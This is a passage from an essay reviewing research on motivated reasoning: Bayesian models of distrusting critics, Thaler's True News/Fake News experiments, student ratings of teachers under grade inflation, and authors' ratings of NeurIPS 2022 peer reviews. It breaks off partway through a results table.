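The experiments described so far don't fully answer this reply. In the two experiments on ability and the one with the saliva strip, the bad result was probably also the less expected one, so they can't separate the effects of surprise and disappointment. The experiment on TAA does better, but expectations could still explain much of its result. Suppose a healthy woman thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that she has a harmful enzyme and a 50 per cent chance that she has a beneficial one, and that the test never misses either. If the false-positive rate is 10 per cent, a positive result should leave her about 34 per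 cent sure that she has the harmful enzyme, but 91 per cent sure that she has the beneficial one. If the rate is 0.05 per cent, she should be more than 99 per cent sure in both cases. So a sensible person with no wishes about the result could also be much more sensitive to the error rate after bad news, but the reliable test should almost fully convince her. The participants with bad news became only somewhat more convinced. Expectations have more trouble explaining that remaining doubt, unless the participants didn't believe the error rate or didn't know how to use it. The effect of cognitive load can't settle the matter, because people who check a result out of surprise also need time to think.

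Kunda's 1987 experiment controls for expectations more directly. Men and women read a scientific article claiming that caffeine caused serious health problems in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but there was no such difference among men. The men served as a comparison group, since they presumably had much the same beliefs about caffeine but nothing to fear from the article. When the article described only mild health problems, the difference among women disappeared too.

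This argument still has a gap, because Kunda could not assign women at random to years of drinking coffee. A woman who has drunk a lot of it and feels well has some evidence against a claim that it causes serious harm, but much less against a claim that it causes mild harm, which she might not have noticed. The men had no comparable experience, because the article was not about them. Reasonable doubt could therefore produce the same pattern, although it seems a strained explanation of why there was no effect at all for mild risks.

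Another experiment kept expectations the same by changing only the timing of the result. In 1982, Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues had people take an intelligence test and then pedal hard on an exercise bicycle. One, five or nine minutes after getting off, they learned whether they had succeeded or failed. After one minute, they were still physically worked up and knew the exercise was the cause. After five, they were still worked up but no longer connected the feeling with the bicycle, so they took it for a reaction to their score. After nine, they had calmed down. Only the five-minute group was strongly self-serving, attributing success to ability and failure to luck.

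The three groups had no reason to differ in how well they expected to do, so expectations can't explain why one was so much more self-serving. How strongly people felt about the result, or thought they felt, must have mattered. This is probably the best evidence here that a motive plays some part in reactions to a bad test result. But Gollwitzer and colleagues asked people about luck and ability, and someone who blames bad luck for a low score may still think well of the test. No experiment described here both controls for expectations in this way and asks people to rate the test.

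### Replications

Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken (1992) replicated the result about caffeine. They had people read reports that claimed either a strong or a weak link between caffeine and a health risk, and again the women with the most to fear were the least convinced. These women also tried hardest to find flaws in the research and found the most, as unequal scrutiny would predict.

The evidence on the enzyme tests is less independent, because although several experiments agree, Ditto was an author of all of them. No other team seems to have published a preregistered replication, in which researchers commit to their predictions and analysis beforehand, of the saliva strip experiment or of the experiments on intelligence and social sensitivity. Many well-known social psychology findings from those decades have turned out weaker, or failed to appear, when other teams repeated the experiments.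 The direction of the effect on test ratings is more believable than its size, because several kinds of test have produced it. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviewed the main publications on motivated reasoning and concluded that basic questions about it are still unanswered.

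## An experiment that separates motivated from reasonable distrust

To tell distrust caused by wounded pride from reasonable doubt, an experimenter needs to know how much credibility a critic would lose with a recipient who had no pride to protect. Bayes' rule gives the size of this loss, which can be large.

### Losing trust in a judge without a motive

Suppose a writer is 80 per cent sure that her draft is good, and she shows it to a judge she knows nothing about. A competent judge gives the right verdict 90 per cent of the time, and an incompetent one gives it half the time. She thinks this judge is equally likely to be competent or incompetent.

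The judge calls the draft bad. A competent judge would do this 26 per cent of the time. That is the chance that the draft is good and the judge makes a mistake (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08) plus the chance that the draft is bad and the judge notices (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18). An incompetent judge would call the draft bad 50 per cent of the time. So the writer's belief that the judge is competent should fall from 50 per cent to 0.26 ÷ (0.26 + 0.50), or about 34 per cent. If the judge had called the draft good, that belief should have risen to about 60 per cent.

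She should also think less of the draft. Averaged over both kinds of judge, a good draft gets a bad verdict 30 per cent of the time and a bad draft gets one 70 per cent of the time, so her belief that the draft is good should fall from 80 per cent to 63. The same calculation for writers with other opinions of their drafts gives these results:

| Belief that the draft is good, before the verdict | Belief that the judge is competent, after a bad verdict | Belief that the judge is competent, after a good verdict | Belief that the draft is good, after a bad verdict |
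|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 34% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 34% | 60% | 63% |
| 95% | 22% | 63% | 89% |

A writer who is 50 per cent sure her draft is good learns nothing about a judge's competence when the judge calls it bad, because a competent judge and a coin-tosser are equally likely to do so. The same is true of a detached observer who hasn't read the draft. If the writer expects the draft to be bad, praise makes the judge less credible to her, as it did among Swann's less confident participants.

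But even the writer who is 95 per cent sure of her draft should end up a little less sure. A writer who calls the critic incompetent and remains exactly as pleased with the draft distrusts the critic more than the evidence justifies, unless she was certain to begin with.

### News outlets that agree with their readers

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, applied the same reasoning to the news. In their example, a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will sensibly conclude that the newspaper has poor information or poor judgement. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore has a reason not to print the story, even if its editors believe it.

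In their model, some outlets always learn the truth and others get information that is usually right. Although readers want only the truth, owners who want only profit still slant their reports towards what readers already believe, because readers take agreement as a sign of quality. The slant can leave everyone worse off, including the owners. A flattering press therefore doesn't prove that readers want flattery.

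People's opinions of real outlets fit this account. In a survey that Gentzkow and Shapiro cite, nearly 30 per cent of conservatives said they could believe all or most of what they heard on Fox News, against less than 15 per cent of liberals. For National Public Radio, a non-profit broadcaster, the figures were under 20 per cent of conservatives and over 35 per cent of liberals. Gentzkow and Shapiro also pointed out that firm beliefs could explain the well-known experiment on capital punishment, in which people faulted the study that contradicted them, as well as wishes could. But the survey can't rule out a role for wishes, because conservatives presumably like conservative conclusions as well as believing them.

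In the model, outlets slant their reports less when readers soon find out who was right, as with weather forecasts. Gentzkow and Shapiro report that local sports columnists don't excessively favour the home team when predicting results. They expect more slant in coverage of a foreign war, where the truth may take years to emerge. Competing outlets can also expose one another's mistakes. An evaluation of a draft is more like war coverage than a weather forecast, because no later report reveals the draft's true quality.

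### True News and Fake News

Because people's wishes and beliefs usually agree, the economist Michael Thaler looked for a way to separate them. In *The Fake News Effect* (2024), he put every participant in the position of the writer who is 50 per cent sure.

Participants first answered a factual question with a number. In one question, they were told that the murder and manslaughter rate in the United States was 54 per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and were asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of his presidency. They had to give their median guess, the number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

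Suppose a Republican supporter guessed 56, about the average for Republican supporters. The computer then picked one of two imaginary outlets at random: True News, which always sent correct messages, or Fake News, which always sent false ones. It showed her the outlet's message without naming the outlet. The message was either that the answer was greater than 56 or that it was less. She then estimated the chance that it had come from True News, on a scale from 0/10 to 10/10.

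A message that the answer is greater than 56 comes from True News if the answer is above 56, and from Fake News if it is below. She has just said that 56 is equally likely to be too high or too low, so the message doesn't help her tell which outlet sent it. The same is true of a message that the answer is less than 56. She should therefore give the same estimate of the chance that the message came from True News, whichever message she sees. If she trusts the "greater than" message more, her beliefs about crime can't be the reason, but a wish to believe that crime rose under Obama could be.

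Thaler paid participants three dollars plus a chance of a ten-dollar bonus. More accurate guesses and estimates raised that chance, so participants had a financial incentive to answer honestly.

He described their reasoning with an equation in log odds. The odds that an outlet is truthful are the probability that it is, divided by the probability that it isn't, and taking the logarithm turns Bayes' rule into a sum:

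log odds(True, given the message) = log odds(True beforehand) + log[P(message | True) ÷ P(message | Fake)] + φ × [m(True) − m(Fake)]

The first two terms on the right, the person's starting opinion of the outlet and the strength of the evidence in the message, are Bayes' rule. Thaler added the last term. In it, m(True) and m(Fake) are how attractive the person finds the idea that the message came from True News and Fake News, respectively, and φ (phi) is her susceptibility, or how far such wishes sway her. Someone who reasons perfectly has a φ of zero.

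The middle term is zero in this design because both outlets are equally likely to send either message, so the ratio of those probabilities is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Any difference between reactions to welcome and unwelcome messages must then come from the last term. If that term is 0.2 for a welcome message and −0.2 for an unwelcome one, a person who starts at 50 per cent will put the chance of True News at about 55 per cent after a welcome message and 45 per cent after an unwelcome one.

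The design also controls for some ordinary errors, such as clinging to first opinions or responding too weakly to evidence, because these should affect both messages equally. But it can't show whether a person has a strong wish or is easily swayed by a weak one, because it measures only the product of φ and the wish.

### What participants trusted

Thaler recruited participants in June 2018 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed data from the 987 who passed his attention checks. They answered nine political questions, three neutral ones and one about their own performance. On the political questions, they rated a message 9.1 percentage points more likely to be from True News when it favoured their own party's view than when it opposed that view. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics and was larger among strong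 partisans than among moderates.

Thaler used the neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, as a baseline. Compared with news on those questions, participants trusted welcome political news about 4 points more and unwelcome political news about 5 points less. The bias therefore included both distrust of bad news and credulity about good news.

Participants also trusted Fake News more than True News on political questions, by 6 points, because Fake News sends the more welcome message to anyone whose guess is already wrong in the direction they would like. For example, the Republican supporter guessed 56 when the true rate was 53, so True News would tell her that the answer was lower, while Fake News would tell her it was higher, which she would like to hear. Participants would have earned more by ignoring the messages and answering "5 out of 10" every time,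 which was worth 75 points. They averaged about 66, although careless estimates probably account for some of the loss.

Thaler asked half the participants to guess the answer again after reading the message. They followed welcome messages more often than unwelcome ones, but this difference disappeared after he controlled for how much they trusted each message. In this experiment, people gave less weight to unwelcome news because they thought less of its source.

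In July 2019, Thaler repeated the experiment with 1,050 new participants. He preregistered his predictions about politics this time, whereas he had registered the original experiment only in May 2020, nearly two years after running it. The gap was 7.1 points on questions with the original wording and 3.5 points on new or reworded ones. Three of the original topics no longer gave a significant result by themselves. The bias is therefore probably real but smaller than the first experiment suggested, and it depends on the question.

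### News about oneself

The question about the participant's own performance most closely resembles a person judging a critic. After answering twelve questions, participants guessed how many of 100 earlier participants they had outscored. A message that the true number was lower than their guess is an unfavourable evaluation, and a participant who concludes from it that the source is probably Fake News is discrediting the source without evidence.

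On average, participants trusted good news about themselves more than bad news, but men and women differed. In *Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020), men trusted good news about 12 points more than bad news, while the gap for women was half a point. On the political questions, men and women were about equally biased. Thaler concluded that both are susceptible to motivated reasoning, but that men find it more attractive to believe they have beaten other people.

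Men were also more overconfident. On average, men expected to outscore 55 of the 100 and outscored 49.5, while women expected to outscore 44.5 and outscored 45.4. Thaler found that overconfident people were more inclined to trust good news about themselves. This correlation suggests, but can't establish, that biased trust helps sustain overconfidence.

These findings rest on one question per person about a quiz on politics and American society. Katherine Coffman, Manuela Collis and Leena Kulkarni found that men's and women's responses to news about their performance depend on whether people think of the task as male or female, so women might show the same bias on a different quiz. The average could also be near zero because some women trusted good news too much and others trusted bad news too much. In the 2019 replication, participants trusted good news about themselves 8 points more than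 bad news, but Thaler had not preregistered that comparison and did not test the difference between men and women again.

The gaps in Thaler's experiments are much smaller than the 26-point difference between the writer's opinion of her judge after a good verdict and after a bad one. The writer's figures are invented, and an online quiz matters less to most people than their work does. Still, a confident recipient's sensible doubts could easily lower a critic's credibility more than wounded pride does.

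### Earlier experiments on good and bad news

Before Thaler, economists had tried to measure the same bias by giving people real evidence and checking how far their beliefs moved. In a typical design, a participant estimates the chance that she scored in the top half on a test, then gets a hint that is right, say, three times in four. If she starts at 50 per cent, she should move to 75 after a good hint and 25 after a bad one. If she moves to 70 after a good hint but only to 40 after a bad one, she has given the bad news less weight than the good. Participants know how reliable the hints are, so these experiments measure discounting of the news, not derogation of its source.

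Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people news about their intelligence or their beauty. After good news, people updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. After bad news, they gave too little weight to the strength of the evidence, responded less predictably, and were reluctant to learn more. These differences did not appear in a neutral comparison unrelated to the participants. Markus Möbius and colleagues also found that people learn more from good news about themselves than from bad.

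Other researchers did not find a bias towards good news. Alexander Coutts compared news about people themselves, news about money, and news that was neither good nor bad, and found that people updated lopsidedly in the same way in all three settings. Wishes can't explain this in the neutral setting, where neither answer is better than the other. In *Belief updating*, Barron asked whether people respond unequally to good and bad news that is purely financial. Thaler counts Barron's study among five that found no evidence of a bias towards good news, against three that did, including those of Eil and Rao and of Möbius.

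Thaler attributes the disagreement partly to method. People tend to respond too weakly to all evidence, which can hide a small difference between their responses to good and bad news. His own design avoids the problem by giving them no evidence to respond to. The subject of the news may matter too. In a follow-up with the same design, he found that people had little tendency to trust good news about the state of the world more than bad news when it did not bear on their politics or self-image. That could explain why Barron found no effect with money, but it fits Coutts's results less well, because Coutts also used personal news.

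### Objections to Thaler's design

The argument depends on participants' guesses being their true medians, and a small error would be enough to undermine it. Suppose a participant privately thinks there is a 54.5 per cent chance that the answer is above her guess. She should then put the chance of True News at 54.5 per cent after a "greater than" message and at 45.5 per cent after a "less than" message. This 9-point gap is about the size of Thaler's main result, but it involves no motivated reasoning. Random errors would cancel out across participants, so errors could explain the result only if people tended to guess a little further from their preferred answer than they really believe.

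They might do this if they misunderstood what a median is and gave their average expectation instead, which differs from the median when beliefs are lopsided. Thaler had asked everyone for a lower and an upper bound, each with a 25 per cent chance that the answer lay beyond it. When men guessed their own performance, their guesses were on average 49.4 per cent of the way from the lower bound to the upper, almost exactly in the middle. If beliefs roughly follow a bell curve, the guesses would have had to be about 39 per cent of the way up to produce the men's gap of 12 points. On political questions, about a third of the guesses were exactly in the middle, and the bias was much the same for those guesses.

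Participants might also misreport their guesses deliberately. Someone sure that the answer lies between 0 and 20 could guess 20, lose a few points on the guess, and then know that any "greater than" message is false. But participants did not know in the first round that they would be rating news, and they scored about the same on both tasks in that round as they did later.

The name "Fake News" is another problem, because by 2018 it was a political insult. A participant who ignored the instructions and assumed that Fake News lies at random should still learn nothing about a message's source from its direction. But if she assumed that Fake News was hostile to her party, a welcome message would be good evidence that it came from True News. She should also find welcome messages more informative than unwelcome ones that she trusted equally, and Thaler found no sign of this in the second guesses.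 He acknowledged that his data were too imprecise to rule out that some participants thought this way. This is less of a concern for the question about performance, since few people would think a news outlet was biased against them when reporting their quiz scores.

Perhaps some participants were only cheering for their party and would pay a little for the pleasure. Thaler replied that such participants would already have cheered with their first guess and would have no reason to move further in the same direction afterwards, but many did.

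Second thoughts are harder to rule out. A participant may guess hastily, then see the question again on the next page, think harder, and realise that her real view is closer to her party's. Given that view, it would be reasonable for her to trust a welcome message more. Thaler replies that participants spent about as long on welcome messages (14.6 seconds) as on unwelcome ones (14.8 seconds). But second thoughts could still explain the result if a few more seconds of thought, after any message, brought people closer to their party's view. Asking participants to reconsider their guesses before they saw a message would be a better test. Even if second thoughts did explain the result, they might themselves be motivated, and Thaler acknowledges that this explanation overlaps with his own.

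His participants were not typical Americans either, since about 64 per cent preferred the Democratic Party and 27 per cent the Republican. He also dropped the 313 people who failed his checks. Including them reduces the political gap from about 9 points to 7, probably because inattentive people give more random answers.

### More recent research

Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, used a different design to study similar behaviour in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom. Participants took a quiz in which they judged news items on immigration, climate change, inequality and science, then took it again with a report on each item that was informative but sometimes wrong. They were generally reluctant to revise their answers, and even more reluctant when the report contradicted an answer that suited their views. Those who overestimated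 their own quiz scores also learned less from the reports.

More intelligent participants were generally better at judging the news, even when the truth went against their views. On science news, however, participants who scored higher on a reasoning test were more biased when they revised their answers. Cefala and colleagues suggest that views on science may be a larger part of such people's identity. Participants who trusted institutions more showed less bias when they first judged the news, so a general distrust of sources may make people more likely to dismiss particular ones.

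This experiment raises the writer's problem again because the reports contained real evidence. Someone with firm views about immigration has probably read more that supports them, so she has some reason to doubt an unreliable report that contradicts her. Thaler's participants had no such reason, but they were judging an imaginary outlet that was always right or always wrong and gave no arguments for its verdict. People who receive ordinary criticism also get arguments, and can look for flaws in them.

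## Students who rate the teachers who graded them

Universities that have students rate their teachers often do so near the end of each course, and many use the ratings to decide on promotions, pay rises and tenure. The teachers also grade the students, so each side has something to lose from the other's judgement. Students often fill in the form before they learn their final grade, in which case they are reacting to their marks so far and the grade they expect.

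Students who expect better grades tend to give better ratings. Greenwald and Gillmore (1997), in *Grading Leniency Is a Removable Contaminant of Student Ratings*, analysed samples of about 200 courses or more from three studies at the University of Washington. The coefficient linking expected grades to ratings averaged 0.45, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

Students may rate teachers lower for giving them low grades, out of spite, wounded pride or honest doubt about the teacher. Good teachers may also help students learn more, so that both the high grades and the high ratings are deserved. Keen students may earn better grades and enjoy the course more. Courses known for generous grading may attract students who mainly want a good grade and are pleased to get one. If good teaching fully explained the link between grades and ratings, strict grading would not lower a good teacher's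 ratings.

### Comparing students in the same class

Greenwald and Gillmore looked for patterns that would favour one explanation over another. They found that grades and ratings also went together within a single class, so differences between teachers can't be the whole explanation. Ratings were more closely related to how a student's grade compared with their usual grades than to the grade itself. General keenness doesn't explain that, because a keen student does well everywhere. But a student who finds one subject unusually interesting might do better than usual in it and also like the course more.

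About 100 instructors agreed to add questions to their rating forms about whether their handwriting was legible, their voice was audible and the classroom had good equipment. Students in the same room saw the same handwriting and equipment, yet those who expected higher grades rated all three more favourably. Courses with higher average grades did not get more favourable average answers. Keen students may sit at the front, where it is easier to read the board and hear the teacher, but that doesn't explain the ratings of the equipment. Greenwald and Gillmore concluded that lenient grading raises ratings and that universities should correct for it statistically.

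They also found that courses with higher grades had lighter workloads. If higher grades reflected more learning, one would expect those students to have worked harder.

All of this evidence is correlational. A student who dislikes a teacher from the first week may stop working, expect a low grade and give low ratings, even for the projector. Two other studies looked at what happens when students' grade expectations change or become firmer. *Cognitive Consistency Theory and Student Evaluation of Teacher Effectiveness* (1975) surveyed 108 business students in the first and last weeks of term. When students' grade expectations changed, their ratings of the instructor changed in the same direction. Lin's *A Closer Look at the Relationship between Grades and Teacher Evaluation* compared students who had taken a midterm exam and seen their results with students who had not. Grades were significantly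 related to ratings only in the group that had seen results. This is consistent with students reacting to their grades, but a midterm also gives them information about how well the teacher has prepared them.

### Lowering grades

In 1972, David Holmes tested how grades affect students' ratings of their teachers by changing only the grades. The students had all earned, and expected, an A or a B. Half received the grade they expected and half received one a step lower. Those who received a lower grade than they expected rated the instructor's teaching worse, including aspects that had nothing to do with grading. Whether the grade itself was an A or a B made little difference.

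Since Holmes changed the grades himself, neither good teaching nor keen students can explain the result. But these students had been graded wrongly, and some of them presumably knew it. They had good reason to think the instructor graded badly, and perhaps some reason to suspect he was careless in other ways. Holmes therefore showed that students rate a teacher lower after an undeserved low grade, though the effect of a deserved one might be smaller.

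Greenwald and Gillmore list four more experiments, published between 1977 and 1983, in which researchers changed grades in real classrooms and the ratings changed too. Few researchers would now get permission to give students false grades. A policy change at Wellesley College, a selective women's college in Massachusetts, produced something similar without deceiving anyone.

From autumn 2004, Wellesley expected the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students to be no higher than 3.33, a B+. Most science departments and economics already graded below that level, so the cap affected mainly the humanities and the other social sciences. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, compared the change in the affected departments with the change in the others over the same years. This comparison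 removes the effects of college-wide changes, such as a shift in how students used the rating form.

Grades in the affected departments fell by about a sixth of a letter grade relative to the others. Before the cap, 29 per cent of their grades were straight As, and the cap reduced that share by about 14 percentage points. Most of the lost As became some kind of B, and very low grades were no more common than before.

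Students rated each professor on a four-point scale from "do not recommend" to "strongly recommend". In the affected departments, the average rating fell by 0.11 points from about 3.4. The share of students who strongly recommended their professor fell by 5 percentage points from 61 per cent, and the share who did not recommend them rose from about 5 per cent to just over 7. Each extra year a professor had worked at Wellesley was associated with a rating about 0.009 points higher, so the fall was about as large as the gain associated with twelve years' experience.

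Low turnout can't explain the fall in ratings, because students had to submit the form to see their grades promptly and nearly all of them did. Students on the affected courses also had much the same test scores as before, so the courses had not drawn weaker students. But enrolment in those courses fell by almost a fifth. If the students who stayed away were those who cared most about grades, the ratings would have fallen further had they enrolled.

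Because the cap was public, students could know why their professor was giving fewer As, and those who did had little reason to think him a worse teacher. Reasonable doubts about his competence therefore explain less here than in Holmes's experiment. Some professors may have changed their teaching as well as their grading, for example by spending more time defending their marks, and Butcher and colleagues could not observe that.

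### Ratings and later learning

If students give good teachers high ratings, a teacher's ratings should predict how much students learn. In 1981, Peter Cohen pooled studies of courses in which several teachers taught separate groups that then sat the same exam, and found that groups with higher-rated teachers did moderately better. When Bob Uttl, Carmela White and Daniela Gonzalez reanalysed this literature in 2017, they found that the relation came mainly from small studies and was minimal or absent in large ones.

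An end-of-course exam is also a limited measure, because a teacher can drill students for it. Two teams instead used students' performance in later courses, at institutions that assign students to teachers at random, so the best students could not choose the best teachers.

In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) studied introductory calculus students at the US Air Force Academy, who all followed the same syllabus and sat the same exam. Each professor marked one question for every student, so professors had almost no way to raise their ratings by marking generously. Carrell and West measured each professor's effect on students' results in calculus and in the later compulsory mathematics, physics and engineering courses that build on it. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised results by about 0.05 standard deviations on either measure, which is a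 small effect.

They then compared these effects with students' ratings on six questions from the form. The table shows how many standard deviations higher or lower a professor's effect was for each extra rating point.

| Question on the form | Effect on results in calculus | Effect on results in later courses |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, well-organised instruction | 0.51 | −0.46 |
| Value of questions and problems raised | 0.70 | −0.59 |
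| Knowledge of course material | 0.56 | −0.44 |
| The course as a whole | 0.49 | −0.39 |
| Amount learned | 0.59 | −0.47 |
| Effectiveness in helping the student learn | 0.54 | −0.45 |

Students preferred the professors who got them through the calculus exam to those who prepared them for what came afterwards. The professor whose students had the worst later results ranked sixth in the ratings. Students of professors who had taught for more than three years did worse in calculus but better later, perhaps because these professors taught the subject more broadly and focused less on the exam.

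Three of the six negative figures are significant only by a lenient standard. In Carrell and West's main model, the relation between a professor's effect on calculus results and on later results was weakly negative and could easily have been zero. They also acknowledged that students who did badly in calculus may have worked harder afterwards to make up for it.

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, among students who entered in 1998. The university randomly assigned them to a different class for each compulsory course, and all classes in a degree programme sat the same exam. Teachers whose students did better in later courses got worse ratings. A one-standard-deviation improvement in this measure lowered the rating of overall teaching quality by about half a standard deviation,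 enough to move a typical teacher from the middle of the ranking to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well in the course's own exam got better ratings, but teachers at Bocconi marked their own students' papers, so generous marking may explain some of those results. To check whether students of bad teachers were catching up later, the researchers adjusted for earlier grades, which made little difference to their measure of teaching.

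Studies of this kind disagree about whether exam results and later learning conflict. Michael Insler and colleagues reported in 2021 that, at the US Naval Academy, instructors who raised scores on a common exam also raised students' results in later courses. Instructors who gave easy grades on the work they marked themselves harmed later results, especially if students liked them and considered them easy.

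These studies count against the view that high ratings reflect good teaching, at least if good teaching means learning that lasts. They are weaker evidence on whether students punish low grades, because Bocconi's students rated their teachers before the exam and so could not have been reacting to its result. Braga and colleagues suggested that students rate teachers by how satisfied they are, which depends partly on the grade they expect and partly on how hard they had to work for it. On this account, demanding teachers get low ratings even from students who will benefit. Two findings support this explanation. Students gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, and classes with more high-ability students gave ratings closer to the teachers' measured effectiveness, presumably because such students find hard work less burdensome.

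### Competence or dissatisfaction

The Wellesley results can't show whether students thought less of their professors' competence or were just unhappy, because the only question was whether they would recommend the professor. A student could think a professor was an excellent teacher and still not recommend his course to a friend who needs an A.

Forms with separate questions should do better. Holmes's students marked the instructor down on more than his grading, which suggests that they had lowered their opinion of his teaching. At the Air Force Academy, the question closest to competence was about the professor's knowledge of the material, which first-year students are badly placed to judge. The answers followed the same pattern as those about the course as a whole. At the University of Washington, the grades students expected were related even to their ratings of the classroom equipment,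 about which a grade gives no information.

The most likely explanation is that general satisfaction affects all the answers, so a low score for competence does not show that a student believes the teacher is incompetent. Some students may still believe it. A university could test this by asking students to predict how well their teacher's class will do on a common exam compared with other classes, and rewarding accurate predictions, much as Thaler paid his participants for accurate guesses.

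Revenge seems to play a small part in how students rate the teachers who graded them. *Cognitive dissonance or revenge?* (2009) varied whether students thought they could punish instructors through their ratings. Students who wanted revenge should have given lower ratings when they thought they could, but the ratings appeared unrelated to this belief. The paper's other theory was that students who expect poor grades blame the instructor to protect their self-esteem. The result is compatible with that, but also with honest doubts about the teaching.

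### The reward for generous grading

If low grades lead to low ratings and ratings affect careers, teachers have a reason to grade generously, whatever students' reasons for rating them that way. Stroebe (2020), in *Student Evaluations of Teaching Encourages Poor Teaching and Contributes to Grade Inflation*, argues that ratings let students reward lenient teachers who ask for little work and punish strict ones. The pressure may be strongest on women, because in several of the studies described earlier bad grades lowered the ratings of female instructors more than those of male ones.

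If ratings at Wellesley rise with higher grades at the same rate as they fell with lower ones, a professor who raised every grade by a third of a letter, say from B+ to A−, would gain roughly 0.2 points on the four-point scale. That is more than the 0.16-point penalty for visiting professors there, compared with other teachers. Marking leniently is also less work than explaining low marks.

The gain may not last. Greenwald and Gillmore found that students tend to rate a teacher higher when their grade is higher than their usual grades. If every teacher becomes more generous, the usual grade rises and no teacher's ratings benefit, but a teacher who returns to the old standard now looks harsh. Grades would then keep rising although teachers as a group gained nothing.

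The average grade at American colleges rose from about 2.4, a little above a C+, in 1960 to about 3.0, a B, in 2006. Stroebe points out that students spent less time studying over those decades, which makes it unlikely that they were simply doing better work. Jeffrey Denning and colleagues reported in 2022 that grades at one public liberal arts college had risen even among students with the same scores on identical exams. These findings are good evidence that teachers have become more lenient, but they don't show that student ratings are the reason.

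Teachers have other reasons to be lenient. At Wellesley, the number of students majoring in the affected departments fell by about 30 per cent after the cap, and a small department that loses students may lose posts or close. When Cornell University began publishing the median grade of each course, more students chose the leniently graded courses. A department could therefore grade more generously to keep its students, even without student ratings. Since spring 2006, average grades in Wellesley's affected departments have crept slightly above the cap, and either student ratings or the need to keep students could be responsible.

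Some researchers think the reward for leniency is too small to matter. Greenwald and Gillmore report that support for the idea that lenient grading raises ratings declined sharply around 1980, and that later authors mostly treated its influence as minor. Herbert Marsh and Lawrence Roche argued in 2000 that grades and ratings are weakly related, and that students give slightly higher ratings to courses with more work. Susada, in *Students' Grade Vs. Teachers' Evaluation*, found only a weak correlation between midterm grades and ratings at a university in the Philippines. But teachers can still have a real incentive to grade leniently when the correlation among individual students is weak, because a teacher's score is a class average. Differences among students largely cancel out in the average, while the effect of grading everyone more generously does not.

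Teachers may also respond to what they believe about students, whether or not it is true. According to Stroebe, many instructors think the average student wants an entertaining course with little work and a high grade, and feel pressure to provide one. A direct test would compare the same teachers' grading before and after their ratings began to count towards promotion, with an exam marked by someone else to show whether the students had improved.

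Butcher and colleagues concluded that a college has to act as a whole to reduce grade inflation, because a professor who is alone in grading strictly risks low ratings, and her department risks losing students. A college that acts alone faces the same problem. Wellesley's students, applicants and recent graduates all worried that lower grades would put them at a disadvantage against people from colleges without a cap.

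## Authors who rate the reviewers of their papers

Scientists who submit a paper to a journal or conference get reports from anonymous experts, called reviewers, who describe its strengths and weaknesses and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Some journals and conferences then ask the authors what they thought of the reviews. The authors are much like students rating a teacher who has graded them, except that they know the work better than the reviewers do. An author can tell when a reviewer has skipped an appendix or misread a proof, so her low opinion of the reviewer may be better informed than a student's low opinion of a teacher.

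Researchers have long known that authors prefer reviewers who like their papers. Ellen Weber and colleagues reported in 2002 that authors' satisfaction was strongly associated with acceptance of their manuscript, and not with the quality of the review. Shelly Pranić and colleagues found in 2021 that authors at twelve journals across four fields were more satisfied with reviews that recommended acceptance. Surveys at computer science conferences in 2007 and 2012 gave similar results. Konstantina Papagiannaki, who ran the 2007 survey, thought that authors' feedback could identify exceptional or problematic reviewers, but that it was unclear how else a conference could use it.

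These correlations have an innocent explanation, since a reviewer who dislikes a paper may write only a few dismissive lines, which the author would be right to rate poorly. Weber's team found that review quality was unrelated to authors' satisfaction. This counts against the explanation only if they measured quality well, because a poor measure would also be unrelated to satisfaction. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) set out to control for differences in quality by asking people other than the authors to rate the same reviews.

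### Matched reviews at NeurIPS 2022

The study took place at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main conferences in machine learning. Conferences in this field review full papers and are often where researchers finally publish them, so a rejection matters. The conference received 9,634 submissions, and 7,740 volunteers made 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews.

The volunteers included 3,429 authors, who rated the reviews of their own papers, and 2,395 reviewers, who rated the other reviews of a paper they had reviewed. The 493 meta-reviewers, senior researchers who oversee the reviews for a group of papers, each rated the reviews of one paper in their group. Another 1,423 external reviewers with relevant expertise read a paper they had not handled and rated its reviews. Everyone except the authors was a detached observer, although the reviewers had already formed a view of the paper.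 According to the version published in 2025, *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, the authors had seen their reviews but the conference had not yet decided which papers to accept.

Volunteers rated the overall quality of each review from 1 (generic or dismissive) to 7 (greatly helped the authors or the decision), with 4 for an acceptable review in which nothing stood out. They also rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, that the review showed an adequate understanding of the paper, covered what it should, supported its judgements and gave constructive feedback.

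Authors clearly tended to rate reviews higher when the reviewer had given their paper a higher score, while the other groups showed no strong trend. To measure the authors' preference more carefully, Goldberg and colleagues looked for pairs of reviews, one recommending acceptance and one rejection, that met three conditions. Both reviews were of the same paper, and the same author had rated both. The longer review was at most one and a half times the length of the shorter. At least two people other than the authors had rated each review, and their average ratings for the two reviews were within one point of each other.

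Across 418 such pairs, the author rated the accepting review higher 82% of the time, counting each tie as half. No preference would give 50%. The table gives the results for each question.

| Question about the review | Scale | Average gap in favour of the accepting review | Chance that the accepting review scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 7 points | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| Supports its judgements | 5 points | 1.28 | 0.80 |
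| Constructive | 5 points | 1.15 | 0.77 |
| Understands the paper | 5 points | 1.12 | 0.78 |
| Covers what it should | 5 points | 0.97 | 0.76 |

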